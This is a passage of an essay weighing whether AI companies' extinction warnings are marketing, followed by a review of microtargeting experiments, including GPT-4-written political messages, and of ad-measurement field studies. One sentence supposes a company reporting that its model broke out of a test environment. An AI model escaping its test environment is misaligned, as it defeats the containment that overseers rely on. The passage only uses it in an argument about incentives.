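Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, and noted that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The post deserves no more weight than a sales claim if it was marketing, but it deserves more if it was a blunder, because it would then be an admission against interest.

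A warning could help a company by impressing investors. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He thinks the warnings are part of the pitch whether or not the people giving them intend it.

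Warnings could also help companies with regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives' talk of harms that have not happened yet makes documented harms such as discrimination look small and implies that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the cigarette companies, which from 1953 responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research.

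Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months afterwards she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But this sequence doesn't show that the warning led to her push, which ordinary lobbying or worries about European competitiveness could also explain. Kayser-Bril also points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 and then carried on developing it. That looks bad, though someone who wants every company to stop together may see no point in stopping alone.

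Rules can also benefit large companies by keeping out competitors. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the US government should license companies to train AI models, and the head of Stability AI, a competitor, replied that licences "are a kinda moat", as The Conversation reported. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, makes the same point about recent calls for regulation, arguing that rich companies could afford to comply but newcomers could not.

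Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (in this debate, mostly the risk of human extinction) and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would become unavoidable. They also blame Silicon Valley figures for bringing alarmist claims into research and so attracting attention, political power and venture capital. The review is good evidence that much of this literature is speculative, but it can't establish why executives give warnings, because journal papers don't record executives' motives.

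The idea that AI could threaten humanity is older than the AI companies and Yudkowsky's early warnings. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which disputes the recent predictions, traces their reasoning to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a self-improving machine could set off an "intelligence explosion", and to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls the warnings criti-hype, but also reports that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. The industry has done a lot to spread the idea, but Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes too far in calling it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

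People with no AI company to promote give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise technology companies freely, and he has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But Goldman's proof applies to these people too. If Hinton, Hubinger and Coxon all took their argument from Bostrom, their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that each would have noticed if the argument were wrong.

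Insiders are also more reliable witnesses on some subjects than others. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon's time at OpenAI and Anthropic, about three years, qualifies him to report what people there think, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

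Warnings can also hurt the companies. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, helped to draft it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Warnings may also put off customers. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and calls the idea absurd. Not all the companies give such warnings. Nick Clegg, while he was an executive at Meta, dismissed many of the predictions as speculative.

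If the marketing theory is entirely right, companies would be equally likely to warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a warning should not change one's estimate of the probability of disaster. The ratio would fall below 1 only if companies were more likely to warn of imaginary dangers than of real ones. This is possible, since cigarette companies hid a real danger, but nobody has shown that AI companies behave this way.

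The ratio should also differ from one warning to another. A company risks little by saying in general terms that AI might one day be catastrophic, and nobody can check the claim soon, so the ratio should be close to the seller's 1.2. A company that reports that its own model broke out of a test environment risks lawsuits and gives outsiders something to investigate, so the ratio should be higher, although the report also advertises the model's capabilities.

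### The critics' own incentives

People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported Altman's accusation about the Mythos model, but he runs Anthropic's main competitor and had signed the extinction statement himself. Clegg's employer also sold AI. The news site Zeteo put *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) behind a paywall one day after publishing the opposite case, so it could gain subscribers from either. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which accuses the industry of self-promotion, appears on the website of a campaign that asks for donations. Groups that work on the present harms of AI also compete for attention and grants with groups that work on extinction.

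None of this makes the critics wrong, but their confidence should be treated as cautiously as an executive's. *Russell's Teapot*, published by the economics research institute INET, argues that people who make unfalsifiable predictions bear the burden of proof. That is a fair demand of executives who promise superintelligence. But the article also asserts that larger language models cannot produce intelligence and that no AI company has a feasible path to profit, and those claims need evidence too. Critics' forecasts should also be scored just as executives' are. *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (Duarte, September 2024) saw signs that the bubble might be starting to burst. Two years later, according to Serazio, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share sales, though there may still be a bubble.

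Concessions are more informative, because they go against the speaker's own argument. Jacobin's article accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but defends him against false stories about his career. On the other side, according to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to hype their products.

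### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A related charge is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and focuses companies' messages and politicians' bills on the future. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms.

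They find the first premise poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Uuk has an interest in this conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause, but readers can check the argument.

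The best direct evidence is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

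The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, people who had seen the catastrophic headlines rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. Every group in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

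One result did support the distraction charge. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses tested. In the third and larger study, the headlines raised the ratings by 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as the one in the second study is therefore unlikely, but a small drop remains plausible.

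These experiments measured individual opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. They can't show how a legislature divides its time or how a foundation divides its money, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, leaves that question open. The evidence from institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of talk about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects connected with extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the warnings about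 extinction, so the examples are evidence that the warnings didn't crowd out other concerns completely, but they can't rule out that they did so partly.

Talk of extinction can even draw attention to present problems. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses AI companies' own warnings to question why private firms are allowed so much power.

### The objection that hype is the wrong subject

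Blix and the essay's co-author, Ingeborg Glimmer, object to the whole argument about exaggeration. They accept that false claims deserve correction, but argue that the most serious problems come from what powerful people are using AI to do, and that hardly any of these would be solved if all the hype disappeared.

One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with its foreign policy. The software will flag some people wrongly. They argue that these errors serve the government's aims, whereas a critic of hype would call them a failure. Each mistake can lead to another deportation, and everyone has a reason to keep quiet when nobody can predict who will be next.

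Another of their examples is wages. An employer who tells workers that AI could replace them may be able to hold down their pay even if the software does the job worse than they do, as long as it is cheap and passable.

The objection is strongest where the harm doesn't depend on the software's accuracy, as with the visas. A critic who showed only that the State Department's system made many errors might prompt the government to buy a better one. But the government still needs software that can scan a very large number of posts, and somebody can test whether it does. The wage argument depends even more on what AI can do. Workers need to know before they negotiate whether the software can do their jobs acceptably, because if it can't, they can call the employer's bluff.

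## Survey experiments on microtargeted political messages

Cambridge Analytica hesitated when campaign staff wanted to test personality-matched ads. Academic researchers have since run many such tests, mostly as survey experiments.

A campaign gains from matching messages to voters only if it can do three things. It must infer a trait of each voter, such as party or sociability, from the data it holds. It must have messages that work differently on people who differ in that trait, and it must deliver each message to the people it suits.

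### Calculating the targeting gain

Suppose an audience consists of several groups, and group g makes up a share w(g) of it. If message m moves group g by e(m, g) percentage points, then

targeting gain = Σ w(g) × max e(m, g) − max Σ w(g) × e(m, g),

where Σ adds up over the groups and max picks the message with the largest result. In words, the gain is the average of each group's best effect, minus the average effect of the best single message.

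Here is how it works for two ads and two groups of equal size, with effects in percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees ad A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Everyone sees ad B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Each group sees its better ad | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Showing everyone the same ad moves the audience by an average of 2.5 points, whichever ad is used. Matching every person to the right ad moves it by 3.5, so targeting adds 1 point. If the campaign guesses people's group correctly 75% of the time, a quarter of each group will see the wrong ad. Group 1 then moves by 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 points and group 2 by 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points, which averages 3.0. The gain from targeting falls by half, to 0.5 points, and would fall to zero if the campaign guessed at random.

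Matching ads to groups works better than showing everyone the same ad only if the most persuasive ad differs between groups. Suppose ad A moved group 1 by 4 points and group 2 by 3, while ad B moved group 1 by 2 points and group 2 by 1. Group 1 would be easier to persuade, but ad A would be the better choice for both groups, so knowing who belonged to each group wouldn't help a campaign choose between the ads.

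An experiment can also overstate the gain from targeting if it compares matched ads with something weaker than the best single ad. In the table, people who see the right ad move by 3.5 points on average, and people who see the wrong one move by 1.5. Comparing matched with mismatched ads would therefore give a difference of 2 points, twice the true gain. Comparing matched ads with randomly chosen ones can also inflate the result. If the campaign had a third ad that moved nobody, randomly chosen ads would move people by 1.7 points on average. Matched ads would beat them by 1.8 points, although the gain over the best single ad would still be 1. Several well-known studies make one of these comparisons.

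### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

Good evidence supports the inference step for some traits. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers who had also given their personal details and taken psychological tests. The model correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%. Its predictions of openness, a taste for new ideas and experiences, were nearly as accurate as a standard personality test is at predicting the same person's result when they take it again.

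Results for personality in general are weaker. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, by Azucar and colleagues. Correlations between people's digital traces and their personality scores ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, where 0 means that the prediction is useless and 1 means that it is perfect. If predicted and true scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 puts about 63% of people in the correct half of the scale, and a correlation of 0.29 about 59%. In the worked example, 63% accuracy would leave a targeting gain of about a quarter of a point.

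Campaigns have less need to predict some of the other traits, because voter files list people's ages and, in many American states, their party registration.

### Matching product ads to personality

The best-known evidence for personality matching comes from ads for cosmetics and phone games. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three Facebook advertising campaigns run as field experiments of a kind. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers targeted users by single likes that tended to go with a trait. For instance, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" suggested an introvert, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert.

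The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. It reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw ads written for their own personality type were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw ads written for the opposite type, though no more likely to click. The paper's abstract rounds this to "up to 50% more purchases". Its published counts give these rates per 100,000 women reached:

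| Audience | Ads written for introverts | Ads written for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

The 54% figure compares matched ads with mismatched ones. A retailer without personality data would have shown everyone the introvert ads, which did better overall. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, that would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matched ads. The gain from targeting is therefore about 11%, or 1.5 purchases per 100,000 people. Even this gain depends on extraverts having bought more after seeing the extravert ads. They made 117 purchases after seeing those ads and 90 after seeing the introvert ads, from audiences of similar size, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

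In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads again did better than mismatched ones, with 31% higher odds of an installation. But the ad designed for people low in openness did better in both groups. Among people low in openness, 0.96% of those shown it installed the app, compared with 0.41% for the other ad. Among people high in openness, the rates were 0.54% and 0.48%. Showing that ad to everybody would have worked at least as well as matching. The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. A gentle ad about winding down after a hard day produced a higher installation rate than the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!", 0.37% against 0.32%. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the gentle ad may simply have been better, although Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

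Dean Eckles and two colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2018: nobody had randomly assigned people to the ads. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains why this happens when researchers use a platform's own tools to compare two ads. The platform's software decides which users see each ad, partly based on its content, so two ads aimed at the same audience reach different people within it. A party-themed beauty ad might reach extraverted women who often shop online, while a quieter one reaches extraverted women who rarely do. The party ad would then sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues found that their results held when they controlled for age, but they couldn't control for everything the software took into account.

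Kosinski nevertheless presented the work as an answer to the question Cambridge Analytica had raised. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes him as calling the technique "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". He had been warning about it for years and had no connection with the firm. But most voters already have a party and have heard both sides, so a political ad meets more resistance than an ad that helps someone choose a lipstick.

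### Personality-matched political ads

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used ten ads from a pool of 1,552 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored how much each ad's wording would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive they found each ad on a five-point scale and then took an openness test. The researchers measured mismatch as the distance, in standard deviations, between the person's openness score and the ad's.

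In two studies with about 1,240 participants in total, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. Simchon and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models to rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The models made rewriting easy, but the matching effect was smaller than with the ads campaigns had written. With GPT-3, the older model, the effect was 0.01 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. With ChatGPT, it was 0.03 points.

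They acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that the effects would matter at scale. In a simulation of 100,000 people, removing the typical mismatch persuaded 2,490 more people, while going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. They say such numbers could change a result, since fractions of a percentage point decide some elections.

The simulation counts someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad passes the midpoint of the scale. Individual ratings in this kind of study have a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. If they follow a bell curve centred a little below the midpoint, raising every rating by 0.08 points moves about 2,500 in every 100,000 people past the midpoint. The simulation therefore counts thousands of people as persuaded after a shift of less than a tenth of a point in how people rate an ad, though none of them has necessarily changed their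 mind about a policy or a party. The figure of 11,405 also assumes that the campaign would otherwise have sent everybody the ad that suited them least.

The same research group found a larger gap in Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. In three studies with 1,767 participants in total, people rated matched ads 0.15 to 0.21 points higher than mismatched ads. A pop-up warning that an ad's style seemed tailored to them made almost no difference. If the advantage is real, this result counts against laws that rely on transparency. But the researchers recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, leaving out the middle 40%, for whom a mismatch can't be as large. They also compared matched ads with mismatched ones, not with the best single ad.

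Researchers disagree about whether ratings of persuasiveness predict persuasion. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues add a study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Critics reply that people who already agree with an ad will call it persuasive, so the two measures can correlate across individuals without showing which ad changes more minds. This is a serious problem for personality matching in particular, because someone who enjoys novelty may like the style of an adventurous ad and rate it higher without becoming any more favorable to the party behind it.

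*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 study by Matz and others, used a measure closer to behaviour, the price participants said they would pay for an iPhone after seeing AI-written ads for it. An ad written for extraverts raised that price by $33 for each standard deviation increase in a participant's extraversion. The study measured stated prices for a product, though, rather than votes.

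Simchon and colleagues also cite a review of 702 tests of matching messages to people's motivations. It found an average correlation with persuasion of 0.17. For a question that splits people evenly, this equals a gap of 17 percentage points, larger than the full effect of any political message described below. The review pooled tests on many topics, and researchers are more likely to publish a test that found an effect than one that didn't.

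### Whether voters respond differently to the same ads

The most thorough search for such differences in a real campaign found very little. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an experiment repeated for 29 weeks between March 2016 and the presidential election in November. Each time, the polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch one or two of the campaign ads then in the news, or an ad for car insurance, and asked what they thought of the candidates and how they would vote. In all, the researchers tested 49 ads on 34,000 people in 59 comparisons.

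The average ad moved people's opinion of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Large effects can cancel out and leave a small average. For example, an ad that won over 5% of Democrats and put off 4% of Republicans would appear to have almost no effect. Coppock and colleagues therefore compared viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, and compared ads by sponsor, timing and whether they attacked or promoted a candidate. None of these made a large difference. The one partial exception was that ads favouring the Democrats moved Democrats' opinions by about 0.11 points, while ads favouring the Republicans moved them by about −0.03. Republicans showed no such pattern. This difference among Democrats could help a Democratic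 campaign decide whom to advertise to, but not which of its own ads to show them.

They also point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results for candidate favourability, readers would have seen one ad that backfired badly in May, one that worked very well in October, and two others that backfired. Theorists could then have argued that timing or tone was crucial, even though the full set of results looked much like random variation around a small average.

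The study can't rule out the kind of matching that Nix was selling. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys. In a typical week during the primaries, about 250 people saw each ad or pair of ads, far too few to tell whether an ad worked 2 points better on one type of viewer than on another. They could test general patterns, such as whether Democrats respond more than Republicans, but a campaign might still gain from matching ads to viewers in ways that no theory predicts.

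Differences between ads may be more useful to a campaign than differences between voters. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the ads' true effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of 2 points, almost three times the average effect, though they couldn't rule out that all the ads worked equally well. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger dataset, the complete archive of 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. Selective publication therefore could not distort their results, and they found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were. A campaign can exploit these differences without knowing anything about individual voters by testing several ads and showing everyone the most persuasive one, so microtargeting is worth the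 extra effort only if it works better than that.

### Letting an algorithm choose the ad

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues ran this comparison, and targeting did better. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their 2022 experiment. They started with video ads for two policies, an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people each watched one randomly chosen ad or read only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model used their answers to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person.

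More than 5,000 new participants then saw either the ad with the best overall results, a randomly chosen ad, or the ad that the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics. The model had to be tested on new people because, with so many combinations of ads and traits, some will look like good matches in the original data by luck.

In one of the campaigns, matching ads to people on a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad. In the worked example, that would raise 2.5 points to 4.25. Matching on more attributes did not increase the advantage. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was even smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

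This study is the best evidence for a targeting gain, because it uses the right comparison and measures people's opinions of the policy. It gives little support to Nix's boast of thousands of data points per voter, because if one attribute gives the whole advantage, a campaign can get that attribute from a voter file. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that a campaign that didn't target might be "leaving persuasive power on the table", but that the technique was "clearly not mind control". (MIT News notes that Google and Meta have funded other work by Rand and a co-author.) Rand also said that campaigns would struggle to reproduce the result. A company that sells products on Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign can't see how people voted, so it would need something like the researchers' 23,000 participants for each new set of ads.

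The working paper *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) found an even larger effect, but only in one group. On 28 October 2020, days before the presidential election, 1,416 people each saw one of five anti-Biden ads, chosen at random. A model trained on their answers then chose an ad for each of another 845 people. Among participants who supported neither party and hadn't yet voted, choosing the ad this way raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who planned to vote for him by 7.1. It had no clear effect on Democrats, Republicans or participants overall.

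The study compared targeted ads with a random ad, but Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that 98% of the effect came from giving different people different ads and almost none from showing the more effective ads more often. That makes the result more interesting than most comparisons with random choice. Its main weakness is that it comes from 586 people, who formed one of three groups, each tested on three outcomes. The effect on voting intentions also lost statistical significance under a different method of analysis. The assignment wasn't random, because the control group took the survey before the targeted group, although the switch took less than an hour and the two groups looked similar.

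Jacobs-Harukawa says that a 7.1-point drop among unaligned voters would have reversed the result in Arizona, where they are 35.1% of the electorate and Biden won by 0.3 points. The arithmetic is right, since 35.1% of 7.1 points is about 2.5 points. But Jacobs-Harukawa assumes that the effect of one ad lasts until people vote and that Biden's campaign doesn't respond. The comparison is also with random advertising, whereas the Trump campaign presumably already had some idea of which ads to show to whom.

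### Messages written by GPT-4

Every participant in these studies saw one of a few ready-made ads. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a different message for each voter, which might match the message to the voter more closely. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this in July 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model.

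They recruited 8,587 Americans, who reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words for one of four political positions. For 64% of participants, it received between one and nine of the person's real attributes, with instructions to use them without mentioning them. For 10% it received false attributes, and for 16% it received none. The remaining 10% read no message. Afterwards, everyone answered five questions about the policy. The messages moved support by these numbers of percentage points, compared with no message:

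| Position | Correct attributes | False attributes | No attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The targeted messages did worse on average than the untargeted ones, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226, meaning a gap this large would appear about 23% of the time if there were no true difference). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the targeting gain of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a gain of half a point is quite possible, but a gain of 2 points is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which is also compatible with zero.

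The apparent benefit of targeting also depends heavily on what targeted messages are compared with. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the untargeted messages, they could have reported that messages with correct attributes were 55% more persuasive than messages with false ones, almost the same ratio as in the beauty campaign. That difference was statistically significant for NATO, but not on average. Targeting the wrong person seems to make messages less persuasive, which makes correct targeting look effective by comparison.

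Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for the result. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be similar for everyone. GPT-4 may also get a group's beliefs wrong, or write for a stereotype of the group, which could put off the many members who don't fit it. Participants were 3 points more likely to identify a message as AI-written when it used their correct attributes than when it used none.

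Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with a more balanced sample than Hackenburg and Margetts, whose participants leaned Democratic. In May 2024 they ran one study on immigration with 1,862 people and another on political discussion in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's stated view through a generic message, a message targeted to their background and politics, or a short conversation. The researchers had predicted that the targeted message would be more persuasive than the generic one, but both moved opinions by roughly the same amount. Effects across the study were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between the targeted and generic messages, but could have missed a 1-point difference.

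Argyle and colleagues also had another model summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence. The summaries of targeted and generic messages overlapped heavily, although the wording of the full messages differed. They treat this as a sign that the experiment isolated customisation from the quality of the argument. It could also explain why customisation achieved so little. If GPT-4 gives a young atheist and an elderly Baptist the same reason to support immigration in different words, we can infer little from the experiment about a campaign that offers each of them a different reason.

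### The dispute over what GPT-4 knew

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, the lead researcher on the beauty campaign, wrote a letter to the journal objecting to Hackenburg and Margetts' study. Their main objections, according to Hackenburg and Margetts' (2024) *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, were that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough and that it had worked from "simple sociodemographics" when richer psychological information might have helped.

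Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the point about weak personalisation, and their own data support it. Participants who read a message matched to them were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of an untargeted message to say it would be most persuasive to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. The experiment therefore tested what GPT-4 did with a straightforward instruction in 2023, and a later model or a better prompt might do more. In the original paper, they had already called their results a likely "lower bound". But better models also write better generic messages, so the gain from targeting grows only if tailored messages improve faster.

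Hackenburg and Margetts disagreed with Teeny and Matz about the choice of attributes. Decades of research connect party, age, race and religion with people's political views, and campaigns can get this information, but they seldom have data on personality. Hackenburg and Margetts also pointed out that several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited had not directly measured attitude change.

Teeny and Matz are right that a null result for demographics can't settle the question for personality. But a campaign would have to infer the traits that might help from weak signals, and an error rate of 37% would remove about three quarters of the gain in the worked example. A fair test of their view would measure participants' personalities, compare matched messages with the best untargeted message, and ask about the policy before and after the message. None of the personality studies described here did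 all three.

### Forced exposure and self-reported traits

Except for the Facebook campaigns, these experiments made two of the three steps easy. Participants described themselves, so the researchers didn't have to guess, and the survey software delivered the chosen message to the right person every time. The experiments therefore estimate how much a campaign would gain if it had perfect information about its voters and they all read its messages. A campaign that achieved Tappin's 70% in a survey should expect less in the field, because its data would contain errors and some people would never see their ad.

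A finding of no gain carries over better, since bad data and inattentive readers can't improve the match. But survey experiments could still miss a benefit, because in ordinary life an ad has to get people's attention first, and matching might help with that. Suppose a message moves everyone who reads it by 4 points, whether or not it is tailored, but tailoring raises the share who read it from 25% to 30%. The average effect across the audience would rise from 1 point to 1.2, but a survey that makes everybody read the message would find no gain. In Matz and colleagues' study, the odds of a click were 38% higher when crossword ads matched the audience, but matching did not increase clicks on beauty ads.

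Secrecy is also hard to reproduce in a survey. Carrella and colleagues note that a party can use targeted ads to make promises its opponents never see and so can't dispute, and can even promise different things to different voters. In most of these experiments nobody answers any of the messages, so a message that would normally provoke a reply goes unanswered, just as a hidden one would. A single message also can't adjust to what the reader thinks of it, the way an AI can in conversation.

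Campaigns also use personal data to decide whom to contact, which the targeting gain does not measure. If the campaign in the worked example can afford to reach only half of its audience, it can show ad A to group 1 alone and move each person it reaches by 4 points, compared with 2.5 if it picks people at random. This 1.5-point advantage is larger than the 1-point gain from perfect matching and requires only one ad. However, the advantage depends on some voters being easier to move than others, and Coppock and colleagues found that party and state made little difference to how far people moved.

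## Field experiments on commercial and political advertising

Advertising platforms mainly help their customers by choosing whom to contact. This also makes the effect of the ads hard to measure, because the people who see them were already more likely to buy. Companies have run tens of thousands of field experiments that withhold ads from a random part of the audience, and campaigns and academics have run dozens in politics. In most of these experiments, the ads changed the behavior of very few people, though that can be enough to cover the cost of the ads.

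### Why sellers struggle to measure their own ads

In 2008 the president of comScore, which sells audience data to publishers and advertisers, wrote in the Harvard Business Review that measuring the effect of an online ad on sales was "straightforward". comScore compared purchases by people who had seen the ad with purchases by people who hadn't, and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao (2013) cite this comparison in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* as an example of how such measurements go wrong.

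Suppose an ad costs half a cent each time someone sees it, and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit. The ad breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If the platform shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, the gap in purchases between viewers and non-viewers will be about 600 times the effect of the ad. Even if a statistician adjusted for differences between the two groups and removed 99% of the bias, the remaining error would be six times as large as the effect.

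Random assignment removes bias from estimates of an ad's effect, but the estimates are still noisy. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person, and each person spent an average of $7 at the store over two weeks. If half of every sale is profit, the retailer needs 35 cents of extra sales per person to earn 25% on its ads, an excellent return. But most people buy nothing in two weeks and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so individual spending has a standard deviation of about $75. The extra 35 cents is only 0.005 standard deviations, about a ninth of the effect of an ad that changes 2% of its viewers' answers to a yes-or-no question.

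With n people in each group, the expected effect divided by its standard error is

√(n / 2) × 0.35 / 75.

With 1 million people per group, this comes to 3.3, which is high enough to detect the effect easily. With 100,000 per group, it is 1.04, and the retailer would fail to detect the effect of this very profitable campaign about three times out of four.

Only three of the 25 real experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so an estimate of breaking even could mean anything from a 50% loss to a 50% gain. Lewis worked for Google and Rao for Microsoft, which both sell ads, so their conclusion that most advertisers don't know whether their ads pay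 seems to go against their employers' interests.

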